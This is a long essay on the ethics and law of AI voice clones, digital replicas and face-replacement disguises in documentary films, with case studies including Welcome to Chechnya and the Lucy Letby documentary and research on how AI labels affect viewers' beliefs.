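### *On Top*, *About a Hero* and *Musk*

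The production of *On Top*, which rebuilt the earlier voice of its subject Jaime, came close to ideal consent. The director, Haley Watson, said in Squire's article that the production brought Jaime "through the entire process" and that Jaime was very involved in how it came together. Jaime had written and read the words, so they knew what the voice would say and roughly how. This involvement goes far beyond a signature. It suits the case because a voice from before a person's transition is intimate material for a film, and that person's feelings about hearing it may change. The terms of withdrawal therefore matter more here than for most voice clones.

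Even with Jaime's involvement and consent, viewers still need to be told when the reading was made. Watson chose the clone because she worried that a different voice would take viewers out of the story. The better the clone works, the more easily viewers could suppose that Jaime recorded the diary at the time.

*About a Hero* was made with Werner Herzog's permission but without his involvement, according to Frajman. The director Piotr Winiewicz and his colleagues trained a writing tool on Herzog's interviews, voiceovers and books, and developed a script from its output. In the film, an AI-generated Herzog investigates the death of a factory worker.

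Herzog seems to have given permission in stages. A program note from the Eye Filmmuseum in Amsterdam, written while Winiewicz was still in production, states that Herzog had officially granted it but was convinced the computer would fail. Winiewicz later told a festival audience that permission was harder to get, according to KVIFF's *A Herzog Movie Made by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). In his account, Herzog kept telling him not to make the film while advising him how to make it, and once threatened to sue if he released it without permission. Herzog gave the go-ahead after seeing the finished film and discussing it at length.

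The two accounts are compatible if Herzog allowed the experiment and reserved judgment on the result. Maria should have the same two-stage arrangement, but Herzog had the fame and the lawyers to make a threat credible, and she would need the contract to give her that leverage.

Winiewicz also kept the two claims apart. He told anlen and Cizek, in *The Synthesis*, that he wanted Herzog's approval and, separately, wanted the film to be transparent so that "no one feels cheated or stupid". He put the disclosure and his conversations with lawyers into the opening scene. He wanted viewers to doubt what was real after that, but he had warned them. The film is an easy case in one respect, because Winiewicz doesn't regard it as being about Herzog, whom he calls an "involuntary actor", and nobody will consult it for the facts of Herzog's life.

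Alex Gibney's *Musk*, a film people will consult for facts, uses a digital avatar of Elon Musk. *Why Alex Gibney used a digital version of Elon Musk* (Deschamps, 2026) reports that Musk didn't take part, called the film a "hit piece" and threatened to sue. Bahr reports that the filmmakers consulted lawyers, who approved the use of the avatar. That approval concerned Gibney's legal risk and could not replace Musk's consent.

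Gibney meets the audience's claim fairly well. He tells viewers, in narration quoted in Gault's *The AI in ‘Musk’ Is Cringe* (2026), that the filmmakers decided to "edit together recordings of his actual words" to create a simulated interview with Musk. The avatar's oversized head and exaggerated features also help, although Deschamps reports that Gibney's team meant to mimic Musk closely.

Journalists don't need Musk's permission to quote what he said in public, but the film does more than quote him. Gault found that it lightly edits some of the lines, and in one scene the avatar "grins evilly", an expression nobody recorded, while paraphrasing a Musk catchphrase. The film also puts his words in a new context. A remark about losing a child comes from a conversation with Jordan Peterson, in which viewers can hear the crosstalk and watch Musk's own face. Gault thought every quotation was more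 informative in its original setting.

Gibney didn't need Musk's consent to make a critical film about him. If consent were required, the most powerful people could veto reporting on themselves. That is a strong defense of the quotations but a weak one of the grin, because the public interest in what Musk said doesn't extend to an expression he may never have had. The simulation serves the film's theme, which is a fair artistic reason to use it, but Gibney had the original clips and could have informed viewers just as well with those.

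Lough went further in *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025). After failing to get an interview with the head of OpenAI, he had a chatbot built from Altman's blog posts and interviews, and gave it a cloned voice. He defended this by citing parody law, Altman's lack of response and his status as a public figure, who has "given up a certain right to privacy". Lough was open about the deepfake, so viewers have little reason to complain. The main issue is misrepresentation rather than privacy, because the chatbot gives answers that Altman never gave, and Lough said he had thought it might produce some real ones. A public figure has as strong a claim as anyone else against a film that presents invented answers as a guide to his opinions.

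### The law on digital replicas

American legislators call a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person a digital replica. California's main rule concerns contracts. *Labor Code section 927* makes a clause in an agreement for personal or professional services unenforceable for new performances by a replica, fixed on or after 1 January 2025, if all three of its conditions are met. The clause allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. It lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement covers those rights, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out.

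The rule is weaker than it may sound because all three conditions must hold. It does not apply to a vague clause if a lawyer negotiated it and the contract states the commercial terms clearly, or to a specific clause, even if the person had no help.

Legislators wrote the rule with performers in mind. Its wording mirrors the contract that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed with the studios in 2023, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *California Artificial Intelligence AI Performer Bills Summary* (2024). New York passed a similar law in 2024, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025) notes. Neither rule depends on whether the work is a documentary or a news report. The greater obstacle for documentary subjects is that someone who gives an unpaid interview probably isn't performing services. Maria might qualify if the production paid her to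 act out her side of the quarrel. Her brother has no contract, so neither rule protects him.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give every person a property right in the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas. A living adult could license that right for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

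The bill has not become law. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz did. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he had free speech concerns, including about satire from sites like The Onion. Chris Coons, another sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

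The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the committee reported on 24 June, would give documentary makers a broad exemption. The exemption covers a replica that represents a person as themselves in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner, even with "some degree of fictionalization". The filmmaker loses it if the replica "creates the false impression" that the work is an authentic recording in which the person participated. *Musk* would probably qualify because its narrator explains the simulation. The cloned lines in *Roadrunner* probably wouldn't, so a similar film would need a license from whoever held the rights.

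This exemption mixes the two claims, because a filmmaker who lacks the subject's consent would be safe from the Act as long as viewers weren't misled. With a license, the filmmaker could mislead viewers and still not violate the Act, since the right belongs to the subject and viewers can't sue under it. The Act would therefore encourage disclosure mainly where consent is missing, and the audience of an approved, unlabeled scene would have only the protection that other rules provide.

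The exemption for news is even looser. It covers genuine news and public affairs accounts if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. It has no condition about false impressions, so broadcasters' own rules would have to address them.

In 2025 the Danish government proposed regulating deepfakes through copyright law. Its draft would bar people from publishing a realistic digital imitation of someone's face, body or voice without that person's consent, with protection lasting until 50 years after death. The draft made exceptions for satire, parody and criticism of society or of those in power, unless the imitation amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. The exceptions didn't name documentary or news. Under that wording, a labeled scene with the brother's face would seem to need his consent, whereas NO FAKES would let the director proceed without it. The draft's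 terms may have changed since.

### People who cannot agree

The dead can't approve a scene, so filmmakers turn to their heirs. People can waive only what others owe to them. A widow can therefore agree on her own behalf to hear her husband's voice recreated, but she probably can't waive his claim against misrepresentation. Her agreement is useful mainly as evidence of what he would have wanted, and a letter in which he discussed the matter would be better evidence. Heirs may also disagree with one another or profit from a flattering film.

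The law treats this more as a property matter. Perkins Coie explains that a 2024 California act expanded the state's prohibitions on using replicas of "deceased personalities". The act has exceptions for news and documentary, but the documentary exception doesn't apply if the filmmaker intends the replica to pass for an authentic recording and it does. Under the NO FAKES bill, heirs would hold the right for ten years after the death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they showed recent authorized public use of the voice or likeness. Under the committee's amendment, a film or recording still on sale would count as such use.

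The renewal rule helps the estate of a television star but does little for an ordinary family. If Maria had died in 2010, her relatives would probably have lost the right by 2020, unless her face was still in commercial use. The rule makes sense as protection for a valuable asset but much less as protection against misrepresentation, since a private person who left few recordings is easier to misrepresent than a celebrity whom millions remember.

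Children can say what they want but can't judge what a scene will mean to them as adults. Parents usually sign for them, and in a family documentary the parent may be telling a story that conflicts with the child's interests. The U.S. Senate bill would limit a minor's license to five years, end it when the child turns 18, and require a court to approve it. But another clause lets an authorized use continue on its original terms after the license ends, so at 18 the subject could stop new replicas but not the circulation of a finished film.

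For that reason, a filmmaker should be more hesitant to generate footage of a child than to film one. An adult who wants to show her own childhood can consent for herself, but not for the parents and classmates who appear in the scene.

Maria's brother is a living adult who could consent but hasn't. Maria doesn't need his permission to talk about the quarrel. If she did, anyone who had mistreated a relative could suppress the relative's story by refusing to sign. She may describe him on camera as harshly as she honestly remembers him, and the director should check what can be checked and offer him a chance to answer.

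Maria can consent to the use of her own testimony, but she can't consent on his behalf to a generated scene that uses his face and voice. When she says that he came toward her with his hand raised, viewers hear an accusation and know that she is making it. A generated scene of him doing it no longer shows them that the claim is hers.

If he agrees to take part, the director could let him approve his own figure or supply his own version of the scene. If he refuses, she can still cast an actor or leave his face out. An exception might be justified where the absent person holds public power and there is strong evidence of what he did, as with a minister whose conduct at a meeting is recorded in signed minutes. A family quarrel with one witness on each side falls well short of that standard.

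## Generated faces that hide a source's identity

A digital disguise is a synthetic face or voice laid over a real interviewee. It avoids most of the problems with the generated quarrel, because a real person sat in front of a camera, described something that happened to her, and agreed to let software change her face. The disguise is meant to keep viewers from recognizing her, whereas Maria's director wants them to recognize the people in the kitchen.

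If a generated face successfully disguises an interviewee, it isn't a synthetic depiction of her, because viewers can't identify her, but it may be a synthetic depiction of someone else. When filmmakers use a volunteer's face, the volunteer's friends may see her appear to describe a beating she never suffered. The volunteer also has a claim against misrepresentation, so the production needs her consent as well.

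### Blur, shadow and the reasons for anonymity

Broadcasters have traditionally blurred a source's face, lit the source in silhouette, or filmed only the hands and the back of the head. They have also changed the speed of the voice or had an actor repeat the words. These methods can fail. Under the BBC's guidelines, quoted in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), producers should obscure the hair as well as the face, and blur rather than pixelate because people can reverse pixelation. For a *Panorama* program on gambling, the BBC promised an addict anonymity and blurred his face but used his real voice. Ofcom found that the BBC had violated his privacy, according to iMediaEthics' *BBC's Interview with Anonymous Source Wasn't so Anonymous*.

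The methods also have drawbacks when they work. The director David France called them "dehumanizing" in an interview with Coyle, a film writer for the Associated Press, and argued that the public feels little for people who testify from behind a curtain. Blur can also make a victim look like a suspect. But viewers can see that something has been hidden, and a blur gives them no false information about the face.

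Journalists also need a reason to hide a source's identity. Under the code of ethics of the American Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), reporters should reserve anonymity for people who may come to harm and whose information they can't get elsewhere, and should explain why they granted it. The Associated Press accepts anonymous material only if it is vital to the report, comes from a reliable source, and is "information and not opinion or speculation", according to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* According to Michigan Public (2025), editors at NPR, the American public radio network, also ask whether the source faces consequences for speaking, and they give a specific reason in the story. PBS producers must explain why they are withholding the source's identity and why the source is credible.

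A disguised interview needs one disclosure about the picture and another about the source. A caption such as "digitally altered" covers only the picture.

Better disguises could also weaken the rule that anonymity should be rare. Blurred interviews make poor television, which has given producers a selfish reason to persuade people to show their faces. In its account for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media, the BBC worries that an easy "alternative" face will lead it to grant anonymity to people it should press harder to speak openly.

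### How *Welcome to Chechnya* replaced its subjects' faces

David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows activists who smuggle gay and lesbian people out of Chechnya, a Russian republic whose authorities have detained, tortured and killed them. France promised the people he filmed that even their mothers wouldn't recognize them, before he knew how to keep the promise. In befores & afters' *How 'Welcome to Chechnya' used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021), he recalls trying filters that enlarged noses and changed the shape of faces. The filters made people easier to recognize because they exaggerated the features a mother would know.

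The visual-effects supervisor Ryan Laney found a method that worked. His team started from a nearly finished edit and listed everyone who needed a disguise and every kind of light they appeared in. Twenty-two volunteers, most of them LGBTQ activists in New York, let the team use their faces. France picked many of them from Instagram pictures, looking for a good match with each subject.

Thomson describes in *Digital Disguise* how the crew then filmed the volunteers in a Brooklyn studio with nine cameras. The crew recreated the lighting of each scene, including the fluorescent tubes of a Burger King. The volunteers blinked, moved their eyes, and spoke a sentence containing the sounds of Russian, so that the software would have all the mouth shapes it needed. They didn't act out the scenes. A neural network then laid each volunteer's face over the subject's and matched it to the subject's expressions.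 Russian-speaking volunteers re-recorded the dialogue, because electronically altered voices "just sounded like machines".

Throughout the edit, the team kept the original footage on encrypted drives and away from any computer that had ever been online. The subjects had agreed to take part on condition that they approved the method, and Maria should have the same kind of two-stage consent. France said in Awards Radar's *Director David France and Visual Effects Supervisor Ryan Laney on Shielding Activists* (2021) that the volunteers knew they were taking on some of the risk.

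The film opens with a card that discloses both the alteration and the reason for it: "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised." Laney's team could have made the edges of the new faces invisible, but they left a soft halo and exaggerated it for the first 20 shots. Maxwell Anderson, the film's post-production supervisor, cut some dialogue from the opening minutes so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles. Viewers therefore learn early what the halo means. The Russian activists mostly appear with their own faces, so the halo also shows who is in danger.

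Late in the film, a man known as Grisha goes public at a press conference, and his borrowed face dissolves to reveal his own, letting viewers briefly compare the two.

### What the viewer test measured

France worried that the new faces would repel people, so he asked Thalia Wheatley, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, to test them. She and a graduate student, Chris Welker, showed 109 students a clip in four versions: with the whole face replaced, with the face replaced except for the subject's own eyes, with a cartoon-like filter, and unaltered. According to Dartmouth's *Thalia Wheatley's Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020), the students consistently judged the full replacement the most natural. Most felt that "something seemed off" in the version with the real eyes. Wheatley had expected that version to seem the most natural, since people look to the eyes for signs of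 a mind. Welker suspects that light fell differently on the real eyes and the new face.

Laney told befores & afters that the students found the disguised person slightly less unsettling than the undisguised one, apparently because they feared for anyone whose real face they could see. France remembered about 200 participants, but other accounts agree on 109.

This is more testing than most documentaries get, and it gave France good grounds for choosing the full replacement. But it involved students at one university, and the published accounts concern how the faces made them feel. They don't report whether students read the same emotion in the disguised and undisguised versions, or whether acquaintances could identify the subjects. The version that kept the subjects' own eyes seemed less real than the full replacement, so a natural look is not evidence of fidelity.

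### Disclosure from the start or after a delay

The BBC used face replacement in *I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, broadcast on 7 December 2022. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous keep their identities private outside meetings, so nearly every main interviewee needed a disguise. The narrator explained the technique and the reason for it at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an interviewee was on screen. One interviewee said on camera that people judge alcoholics, and added that "it doesn't matter that it's not my face". The production company told Broadcast that the contributors were happy to have human faces that people could relate to. The BBC considered the disclosure sufficient but acknowledged that it hadn't studied what audiences thought of the faces or understood from the captions.

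Sophie Compton and Reuben Hamlyn's documentary *Another Body* (2023) follows Taylor, a college student who discovers deepfake pornography of herself online. The directors used deepfakes to hide the identities of Taylor and another woman, Julia. The film discloses that Taylor's face is synthetic only after viewers have gotten to know her.

The delay in disclosure is easier to defend here than in most films. Viewers are wrong for a while about whose face they are watching, but the mistake harms nobody. The film corrects it openly and gives them time to reconsider. Being fooled also helps them understand how people could have believed the fake videos of Taylor. But someone who stops watching early, or sees only a clip, never gets the correction.

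Compton said the filmmakers changed only identifying details and kept everything else "just like it happened". Viewers have to trust them on this, because the filmmakers can't publish a list of the changes without undoing the disguise. Lisa Kennedy, reviewing the film for The New York Times, thought it didn't quite resolve the ethical questions raised by its use of the technology.

### *The Investigation of Lucy Letby*

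Netflix released *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* on 4 February 2026. Letby, a former neonatal nurse in England, is serving life sentences for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Some medical experts dispute the evidence. The commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice was reviewing her case when the film came out. The film disguises two interviewees: "Sarah", the mother of one of the victims, and "Maisie", a university friend of Letby's.

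The film's opening notice reads, "Some contributors have been digitally disguised to maintain anonymity", and adds that their names, appearances and voices have been altered. The words "digitally anonymised" appear in the corner of the screen when the two women are shown. *Who Is Lucy Letby?* (Mallikarjuna, 2026), an article on Netflix's site, states that both women consented and that the filmmakers hid their identities "either by request or due to court order".

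The film was about as open as it could be about whether viewers were seeing the women's real faces, but people still hated the faces. Frew reports in *Lucy Letby Netflix documentary slammed for ‘AI’ interview with victim’s mum* that viewers called them "incredibly unsettling" and a dishonor to both women, and that The Standard condemned a "morally egregious use of AI slop". In PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers*, one viewer accepts the need for anonymity but asks why the filmmakers didn't use a shadowed figure. Other viewers wanted actors instead.

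People who post complaints don't necessarily represent the audience, and nobody has published figures on how many viewers minded. Some viewers also missed the notices at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage*. But much of the criticism came from people who knew about the disguise and understood its purpose. They objected that it distracted them from a bereaved mother's account, which a caption can't prevent.

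*Welcome to Chechnya* had a similar opening card and a less obtrusive label, but was received much more warmly, probably in part because audiences in 2020 hadn't yet grown tired of AI images. Its director, David France, also gave a reason that viewers could weigh, whereas the Netflix film's explanation, "to maintain anonymity," only restates the purpose of a disguise. Researchers have since tested whether privacy explanations make generated news images more acceptable. Even in its later statement, Netflix did not specify which woman made a request and which was under a court order. If the order covered Sarah, the filmmakers had to hide her and could choose only how to do it.

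Maisie maintains that Letby is innocent and criticizes the original defense team for calling no expert medical witnesses. Under the AP and PBS rules, which don't bind Netflix, anonymous sources shouldn't normally supply opinion, because the public can't judge who is giving it. This problem would exist without AI, but a lifelike face makes it worse by giving viewers the impression that they can judge her.

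The film also shows Maisie looking at old photographs of herself with Letby, and Frew reports that Maisie's face has been altered in all of them. The filmmakers had to hide her face to show the photographs, but a blur would have hidden it and still let viewers know which parts of the pictures were original.

### Whose expressions viewers see

Press reports disagreed about how Netflix's disguises worked. PetaPixel notes that Esquire described the two women as fully AI-generated, while People magazine suggested an overlay on real footage. Netflix confirmed to TV Guide that AI altered both contributors, but the film's credits don't mention the alteration.

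The difference affects how much of the interviews viewers can treat as testimony. If the software takes the face's movements from the recording, Sarah's trembling lip is her own, and viewers can count it as part of what she told them. If it generates a face to fit the soundtrack, the lip trembles because the model predicts that a grieving woman's would, so her words are still testimony but the facial expressions are not.

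Even software that follows a real face doesn't transmit everything. *Face Anonymization Made Simple* (2024), for example, presents a method that replaces a person's most distinctive features while trying to preserve expression, head position and gaze direction, and suggests using it for documentary interviews. Such methods often reproduce the eyes poorly. Wilson, Shic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards mitigating uncann(eye)ness in face swaps via gaze-centric loss terms* that training usually gives every part of the face equal weight. The eyes take up only about 5.6% of the face, but people looking at a face spend about 40% of the time on them.

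The same researchers asked 39 people, mainly undergraduates, to rate 20 face-swapped clips and 20 unaltered ones on a seven-point scale of uncanniness. The swaps averaged 4.82 and the originals 2.22. The clips came from a dataset released in 2019, so newer software may do better, although viewers of the Letby film still complained about a "dead look in the eyes". An error in the gaze can also change the testimony, because a witness who looked straight at the interviewer may seem to look away, which people often read as shame or evasion. Software that copies movement well could still leave out tears, because a wet cheek isn't a movement.

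The voice needs separate treatment. In *Welcome to Chechnya*, the facial expressions are the subjects' own, but volunteers in New York performed the sobs and hesitations on the soundtrack, so viewers moved by a catch in the voice are responding to a volunteer.

Viewers can't tell any of this by watching. *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (2024) compared face-swapping with blurring and with blocking out the face. Participants noticed the swaps least and preferred them, but some wondered whether anyone had been anonymized. The Dartmouth students' reaction to the real eyes suggests that viewers also can't rely on a convincing face to be accurate. A smooth invented expression could look more sincere than a faithful copy with a flaw.

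### The source's safety and the wording of the label

The label "digitally anonymised" could equally describe a blur, an overlay or an invented face, so Netflix's viewers could not tell from it whether they were watching Sarah's grief or a simulation of it. A more useful label would read: "Her face is computer-generated. The expressions are her own. An actor speaks her words." If the software made up the expressions, the label should state that instead.

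A production can check whether the disguise has changed a source's expressions, even though its audience can't. Somebody with access to the original, preferably an editor who didn't make the disguise, should watch both versions side by side. If the software has turned a grimace into a smile, the shot shouldn't go out.

Naming the software or the volunteer could help someone find the source, so filmmakers should keep such details private where the danger is serious. Stating that the expressions are real gives away much less. France and Laney described their process in detail to the press around the film's release, despite the threat to their subjects' lives.

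Preserving the expressions may be the greater risk. A mother could recognize her daughter's way of pressing her lips together on any face, so the more faithfully a disguise preserves a witness's manner, the more it may reveal about who she is. The source's safety has to come first, because being found by her family would harm her far more than losing some emotional information would harm a viewer.

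CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, decided that it couldn't guarantee the safety of disguising a source with an AI-generated face. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) describes a local team that wanted to disguise a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to a romance scam and hadn't told his family. The software would have given him a new face and voice while keeping his tone and emotions. The standards office refused because it didn't know what the software company would do with the footage, or whether the randomly generated face might resemble a real stranger. It also feared that any new face would unconsciously give viewers a false impression of his personality. CBC then adopted a rule against generating voices or likenesses for confidential sources, and continued to rely on blurring, silhouettes and altered voices.

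The first two objections have practical answers. A production can process the footage on its own isolated computers, as France's team did, and can use a consenting volunteer's face instead of generating one. The third is harder to meet because viewers respond to attractiveness, age and race whether or not they have read a caption. The BBC's account for Partnership on AI leaves open whether changing an interviewee's race would ever be acceptable. Matching the volunteer to the subject, as France tried to do, reduces the problem but leaves more clues to the subject's identity.

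CBC's rule is too strict for a case like Chechnya, where the witnesses had urgent testimony and the filmmakers had months to test a disguise. But it suits a local news team working to a deadline with software it doesn't understand. If such a team can't establish whose expressions the software will show, it should film the teacher in silhouette and have an actor speak his words. Viewers lose something by not seeing his face, but a silhouette makes it clear to them that his face is hidden.

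## What labels do to viewers' beliefs and trust

Most of the norms described so far rely on labels, on the assumption that a synthetic scene can't mislead viewers who know what it is. Studies testing that assumption appear to contradict each other because they measured different things. Suppose the words "AI-generated" appear on screen during the quarrel between Maria and her brother. Viewers may not notice the words, or may misunderstand them. Viewers who do understand them may trust the director less for having used AI at all, yet still believe that the brother threatened his sister.

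### Whether viewers notice

Few experiments show how many people notice a label, because researchers usually make their labels very hard to miss. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) put a warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before a video started. They acknowledge that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed. Some Netflix viewers, for example, at first missed the notices in the Lucy Letby film.

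In the laboratory study *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with no label, with "Made with AI", or with "Made by a human". They tracked people's eyes and recorded voltage changes on the scalp after each picture. Whether or not the label was correct, labeled faces produced a larger N2, a signal that appears 200 to 350 milliseconds after a picture and is associated with detecting something unexpected. People's eyes also stopped more often on labeled faces, but for less time at each stop, and they didn't look longer overall. A label that stays on screen during a close-up therefore probably draws some of the viewers' attention away from the face.

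Faces with a wrong label also produced a larger P3 than unlabeled faces. The P3 is a later signal associated with reconsidering what one has seen. This result does not establish that people automatically look twice at false labels, because the team deliberately picked AI faces that 169 online raters had consistently identified as synthetic. Participants may have seen that "Made by a human" didn't fit, which viewers could not do with generated footage that passes for a recording.

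Some people can't see a caption, but a disclosure in spoken narration would reach them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews by Ide and colleagues in which visually impaired people struggled to use the visual cues that mark AI content.

### What viewers think the words mean

A label's wording affects what people assume about the maker's motives. Höltervennhoff's team summarizes earlier research by Epstein and colleagues in which participants correctly associated "AI generated" with AI but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs of an intent to mislead. Filmmakers should therefore avoid the word "deepfake" in captions, even when a scene meets the EU's legal definition of one.

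Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that differed in sentiment, color and icons, position, and level of detail. According to the same summary, all ten convinced participants that the content was AI-generated or edited, but participants trusted some designs more than others. None of the designs changed how much people engaged with the posts. Almost any clear label therefore seems to be enough to tell viewers that content is AI-generated or edited, and good design mostly helps them believe the label.

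A bigger problem is that "AI-generated" doesn't indicate how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers doubted such headlines even when they were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article. Long, Oyewole and colleagues report in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that the effect disappeared when readers got a definition describing a limited role for AI, such as help with drafting. Documentary viewers could make the same mistake about an animated photograph. If one of the moving portraits in *14th* were labeled "AI-generated", some viewers would probably conclude that software had made up the sitter. A slightly longer label, such as "Real photograph, movement added by AI", would prevent that.

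Labels can describe how content was made (process labels) or warn that it may mislead (harm labels). *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. According to the review in LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a process label alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Every post in the experiment was AI-generated and misleading, so the results don't show how labels affect responses to accurate material. Documentary scenes are supposed to be accurate, so a harm label would usually be wrong for them.

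### Viewers who know and still believe

The most direct test of belief is Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), which reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". After watching, participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning that it was impossible to say.

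In the second experiment, which had the fullest design, Clark and Lewandowsky varied both the video and the warning. They also added a general warning that only reminded people that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version of the video in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

| What participants saw | Mean guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
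| Confession drowned out (control) | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's without a warning and 0.91 points above it with a specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60 percent of the effect. The remaining difference was 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment.

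Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain the video's influence, because many participants who believed the warning still relied on the video. In the first experiment, only 52 of the 75 warned participants thought the video was fake. Of those 52, 28 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty, and their average rating was the same as the whole warned group's. In the other two experiments, 45 and 50 percent of the participants who accepted that the video was fake did the same.

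Of the 52 participants who accepted that the first video was fake, 22 mentioned the warning in their written explanations, while 32 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect. People seem to check labels against what they see in the footage. As visual defects disappear from generated footage, filmmakers' labels will lose this supporting evidence.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a serious weakness in the design. Participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional fake video, and some may have answered as if they were discussing a film, meaning only that he took the money in the story, which wouldn't be a mistake. Nothing in their written explanations suggested this confusion, but the experiments can't rule it out.

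Spearing's team, which included both Clark and Lewandowsky, found the same pattern with much larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a podcast guest who claims to have seen a local politician driving the car. The warning was blunter than any documentary label because it added that the content was "likely to be false". It accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. Warned viewers still considered the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, the team also told some viewers that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and this description together cut the video's effect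 by only about half. These experiments make a chance result less likely, but they also used a fictional story, so they don't solve the problem of how participants understood it.

Psychologists explain this persistence partly by the gap that a correction leaves. People who discard the accusation no longer know who was driving, and they prefer an unreliable answer to none. If that is right, Maria's film would do better to give viewers her brother's version than just to warn them about hers. The longer label suggested earlier, which mentions his disagreement, at least gives them a reason to treat the question as unsettled. None of these experiments tested a label like it.

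A full explanation may correct false beliefs that a one-line label does not. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people and found that they could plant false memories of invented scandals and, in some cases, lower people's stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20 percent. In a follow-up with 300 people, the deepfakes had no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after a full debriefing. This result supports returning to a synthetic scene later in a film to show how it was made. Fact-checks seem less effective. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes research in which standard fact-checking failed to undo all the damage to a politician's reputation.

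The effect of a label may also depend on what the scene shows. Mitrevska's team describes an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, who showed people real photographs of faces and described some of them as AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, they lost much of their usual early emotional response to it. Their response to angry faces didn't change. This is one study of still pictures, but it suggests that a label might weaken viewers' response to a happy family scene but not to the brother's scowl.

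### The implied truth effect

When some items carry labels, people also tend to believe the unlabeled ones more. This is called the implied truth effect.

Suppose a film has 100 shots of a family, 80 of them recordings and 20 synthetic. If no shots are labeled, a viewer who knows those numbers should be 80 percent confident that any given shot is a recording. If the production labels 15 of the synthetic shots and overlooks five, 80 of the 85 unlabeled shots are recordings, so the viewer's confidence in an unlabeled shot should rise to about 94 percent. But a viewer who assumes that every synthetic shot is labeled will be 100 percent confident, and will accept five synthetic shots that might have looked suspicious in a film with no labels.

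Viewers can make another mistake even if the production labels all 20. Suppose ten of the recordings come from the wrong year. They are not AI-generated, so they should not carry an AI label, but viewers who take a missing label as a sign of accuracy will trust them more too.

Pennycook and colleagues first found the effect with fact-checkers' warnings, when people assumed that posts without a warning had passed a check. Höltervennhoff's team looked for something similar with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 simulated social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and in the last group, a third of the images were wrongly labeled or wrongly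 left unlabeled.

If labels had made people think harder, their judgments should have improved. Instead, people used the label as a hint about whether the claim was true:

- **False claims with AI images.** People did slightly better with labels. They correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't.
- **True claims with AI images.** People who saw labels were less likely to believe them.
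- **False claims with human-made images.** People who saw labels elsewhere were more likely to believe these.
- **True claims with human-made images.** Labels made no clear difference.

Overall, labels slightly reduced people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with d′ (d-prime), which is z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A score of zero is no better than guessing. People averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At those averages, someone with no leaning toward "true" or "false" would judge about 59 posts in 100 correctly without labels and about 58 with them.

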